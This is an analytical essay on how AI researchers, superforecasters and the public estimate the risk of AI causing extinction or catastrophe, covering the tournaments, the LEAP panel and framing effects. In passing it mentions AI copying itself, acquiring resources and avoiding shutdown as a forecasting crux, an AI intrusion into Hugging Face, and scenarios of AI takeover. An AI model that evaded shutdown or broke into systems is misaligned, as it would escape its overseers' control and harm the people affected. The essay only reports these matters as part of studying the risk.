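That median is five times the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey, but the two groups aren't comparable. AI safety attracts people who are already worried, and the organizers chose whom to invite. The published results also leave out attendees who didn't agree to share their answers. One reader complained that the invitations had favored people with particular beliefs, and that the results could make those beliefs look like the whole field's consensus.

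The question also didn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not even be bad. Even in this group, a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent expects AI to kill everyone.

The summit's 25% figure is good evidence of what a well-informed and worried community believes. Presenting it as the view of "AI experts" in general would be as misleading as presenting a poll of LeCun's company that way.

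### Comparing Hinton and Yudkowsky with the other answers

Hinton's usual estimate of 10–20% is higher than the typical researcher's but not unusual. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts participants, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10%. His own estimate in 2024, before he allowed for other people's opinions, was above 50%, which is much rarer.

The published figures put a limit on how rare. On the question that assumes high-level machine intelligence, the average was 9%, while 38% of people gave at least 10% and another 20% gave between 5% and 10%. Those two groups account for at least

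0.38 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 4.8 percentage points

of the average, which leaves 4.2. Everyone who gave 50% instead of 10% adds another 40 points to their own answer, so at most 4.2 ÷ 40, or about one person in ten, can have given 50% or more. By the same calculation, at most about one in 20 can have given 90% or more. The real shares must be lower, because many people gave answers such as 15% or 20%.

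This question allows the fairest comparison with Yudkowsky's claim, because both are conditional on someone building the AI. However, machines that outperform human workers needn't be superintelligent, so some participants might have given a higher number for a superintelligence. On the other hand, the question included extremely bad outcomes that don't kill everyone, which Yudkowsky's claim excludes.

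Yudkowsky's 99.5% is far above the estimates of nearly all published AI researchers and higher than the highest answer at the safety summit, 95%. The survey suggests that most researchers have barely studied the question, and Yudkowsky could object to their estimates on that basis. But participants who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, close to Hinton's usual range.

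## What non-experts say: superforecasters and the general public

Superforecasters have put the risk of human extinction from AI far lower than AI experts have. Two long projects in which the groups debated the risk changed few minds. In the larger project, the median superforecaster gave extinction a 0.38% chance by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Members of the public expect slower AI progress and fewer AI disasters than either group, yet they are less likely to think AI will do good. Their estimates of extinction risk can differ by a factor of several hundred thousand depending on how the question is asked.

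### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons and diseases as well as AI. Its superforecasters had earned that title mainly by forecasting geopolitical and economic questions with answers due within two years, so most were amateurs in AI. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them.

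Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast. For the long-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute instead rewarded participants who best predicted what the other participants would say, and it gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar reports these medians for the chance that AI causes extinction, from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
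|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the period gets longer, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become dangerous. The follow-up survey that assumed human-level AI by 2070 supports this. Its median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2200 were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, little more than twice as high. But the follow-up didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable.

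Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. This suggests that people can put the risk of extinction from AI well below 1% and still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

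The teams also argued about takeoff speed, and some participants cited the possibility of foom as a reason for a higher estimate. Others expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems, or thought an AI seeking resources might look for them in space.

The tournament's experts weren't typical of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those figures cover experts on every subject, not only AI. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risks were unusually open to strange ideas. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't measure personality.

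### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants had months to discuss the risks and a financial reason to be persuasive, but even the most active rarely changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

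This explanation could apply to skeptics as well, since a wrong forecast won't embarrass them before 2100 either. Some participants gave a more ordinary reason, that the format didn't work very well. They communicated mostly through written comments. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory.

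Forecasters also earned rewards for predicting other people's answers. The fifth of experts who did this best had a median extinction forecast of only 0.24% by 2100, and the best fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%. If people who understand others' views are also better at predicting the distant future, the lower forecasts deserve more weight.

But only five experts were in that top fifth. The two groups were also about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting one another. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have talked a lot about forecasting. Their skill at predicting one another's answers is not much evidence that they can predict what AI will do.

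### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, each of whom the organizers expected to put the risk at 10% or more. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

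The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's position. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists on AI risk.

They were debating whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. In this study that meant extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't have counted.

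| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but little of that was due to the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

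The organizers picked these participants for disagreeing strongly, so their medians can't be taken as the estimates of experts (20%) or superforecasters (0.12%) in general. The study is useful because it tested four explanations for the disagreement.

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explained only a little |
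| They expected different things in the long run | Substantial evidence in favor |
| They had different worldviews | Often part of the disagreement |

The first explanation was popular after the tournament. Scott Alexander, for example, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the argument for extinction risk before. But eighty hours is long enough to understand an argument, and each group could summarize the other's views well, so ignorance can't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

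### Looking for an event that would settle it

To test the second explanation, participants and organizers came up with about 250 cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change participants' minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

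That is surprisingly little for one of the best of 250 ideas. An example from the study shows how a crux can matter a lot to someone and still have a small average effect. A worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event happens by 2030. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to the starting point:

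0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The event would cut this person's estimate by three-quarters, but it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the estimate would rise by less than five points.

The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute says the concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The Hugging Face intrusion was roughly such a demonstration, although breaking into a company is easier for an AI than surviving a determined attempt to shut it down.

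### A disagreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed on more than their forecasts of the risk by 2100 suggest. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

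The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed mainly about timing. The organizers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

This is partly a disagreement about takeoff. The typical skeptic expected roughly human-level AI this century but didn't expect it to dominate the world until centuries later, a much slower takeoff than foom. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long list of tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues say the long delay needs more research.

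The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only some of the gap. When the question changed to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

Skeptics and concerned participants differed most deeply in what they compared AI to. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps.

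In the discussion of the study, one reader argued that this last difference comes from the subject rather than the people. Anyone who predicts that the future will break with the past needs an argument for it, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if an argument can't persuade forecasters with good records to move even from 0.1% to 2%, it probably isn't good enough. This reader added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

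The second reader has a good point that near-certainty needs an argument strong enough to persuade careful outsiders. That point is less convincing as a reason to adopt the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, because superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects and underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

Many of the skeptics didn't find their own numbers reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

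### LEAP and the risk of catastrophe

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Institute launched in June 2025 to collect predictions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Many of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier studies, but the Institute weights their answers to match the US population.

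Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the experts' median estimates under two scenarios and without assuming either. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The scenario results come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the figures that assume neither scenario appear in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

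| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about 12 over the shortest. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

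Much of the gap between experts and superforecasters may depend on which experts took part. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts put it at 5%, closer to the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, which should if anything have raised the later estimate. A likely reason for the drop is that the tournament recruited many people from effective altruism, while LEAP recruited prominent computer scientists, economists and policy specialists.

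The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the least severe disaster considered (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050), compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters' low extinction forecasts in 2022 therefore reflect skepticism about the most extreme outcomes rather than a general belief that AI is harmless.

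The Institute also collects forecasts from AI models. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of 10% of humanity by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts aren't independent evidence, because the models learned about the subject from the same human arguments and surveys, and perhaps from this dispute.

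### A vote share that became a probability

The survey for LEAP's first report asked experts what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The experts' answer was 23%. This became the report's best-known result, stated as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts hadn't given that probability.

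A predicted share of votes is different from a chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% chance of victory. In the same way, an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would see no chance of it getting a majority. Another expert might see a 46% chance that half the panel would choose it and otherwise expect it to get no votes at all. That expert's average forecast would also be

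0.46 × 50% = 23%.

Readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and the Institute corrected the wording. In the corrected version, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and 28% to say the slow one. These figures still show that the experts expected their colleagues to be divided, but not how likely they thought rapid progress was.

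### What the public expects

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress than experts did on at least some measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
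|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's effect will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

For broader human-level AI, the panel counted a system only if it outdid a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it would happen, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039.

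The public had expected less progress from the beginning. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public's median forecasts were lower than the experts' in 71% of comparisons. Only 6% of the public expected AI to master the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, compared with 23% of the experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public's view of how important AI will be by 2040 barely changed, while the other two groups came to expect it to be more important.

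Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

Members of the public expect weaker AI and fewer disasters, but they are also the least hopeful about AI. Their answers about everyday life suggest that many expect it to leave people lonelier and less able to think for themselves, which could happen even if AI never killed anybody. Only 37% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, and 39% thought it would make them worse. Two-thirds expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same share as among the experts.

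A person who says AI will do more harm than good may be thinking about jobs, friendships or schoolwork, so general pessimism about AI is a poor guide to fear of extinction.

### From one in two to one in 30 million

Estimates of extinction risk from people outside the field vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

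People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it, so their answers don't show how the general public sees the danger. The format may also have raised their answers, because the audience had to pick a range, such as 40–60%, whereas the researchers could write any number. The audience's question also added a phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

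In an experiment alongside the 2022 tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI. Their percentage estimate for AI was higher than the superforecasters' and nearly as high as the AI experts'.

The Institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time asking them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It first gave them ten examples of known odds, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president.

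| | Percentage question | Odds question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world. AI would be less of a concern than lightning if the chance were 1 in 30 million, which amounts to about 270 expected deaths.

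Neither number is clearly people's real estimate. People usually see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most fall between 5 and 95, so 2% already feels very low. They usually hear "one in a million" in talk of lotteries or freak accidents. The odds question also made two changes at once: it switched the format to odds and added examples, several of which were extremely rare events. A reader of the study proposed separating the effects by keeping the odds but using more common examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five or a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash.

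The effect is probably smaller for people who have already thought about the question. An employee of the Institute argued that most of the tournament's experts already had views on these risks, and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The tournament's results give this some support, since the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, even when asked for a percentage.

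An effect smaller than the original 600,000-fold one could still be large. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 100, their estimate would be 0.03%, less than a tenth of what the superforecasters gave in percentages. The Institute didn't run this test on either group during the tournament. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewer Luisa Rodriguez suggests that the tournament's numbers may be inflated because extinction is so hard to think about. Karger, the study's lead author, says that the experts' estimates are roughly in line with earlier work. That is only mildly reassuring, because surveys that use the same format can have the same bias.

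The same doubt applies to the 5% median among AI researchers, most of whom had not thought much about the subject. It applies less to Hinton or Yudkowsky, who have spent years thinking about it and whose high estimates follow from arguments they can state. Even so, nobody knows whether Hinton would have estimated 10–20% if people usually discussed the risk in odds.

Comparisons between estimates given in the same format seem more reliable than the estimates themselves. The college graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from all causes when they answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. They had no stable idea of how likely extinction was, but in both formats they attributed a large part of the risk to AI. For the same reason, LEAP's finding that rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely may be more reliable than either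 of the estimates it is based on, 2% and 10%.
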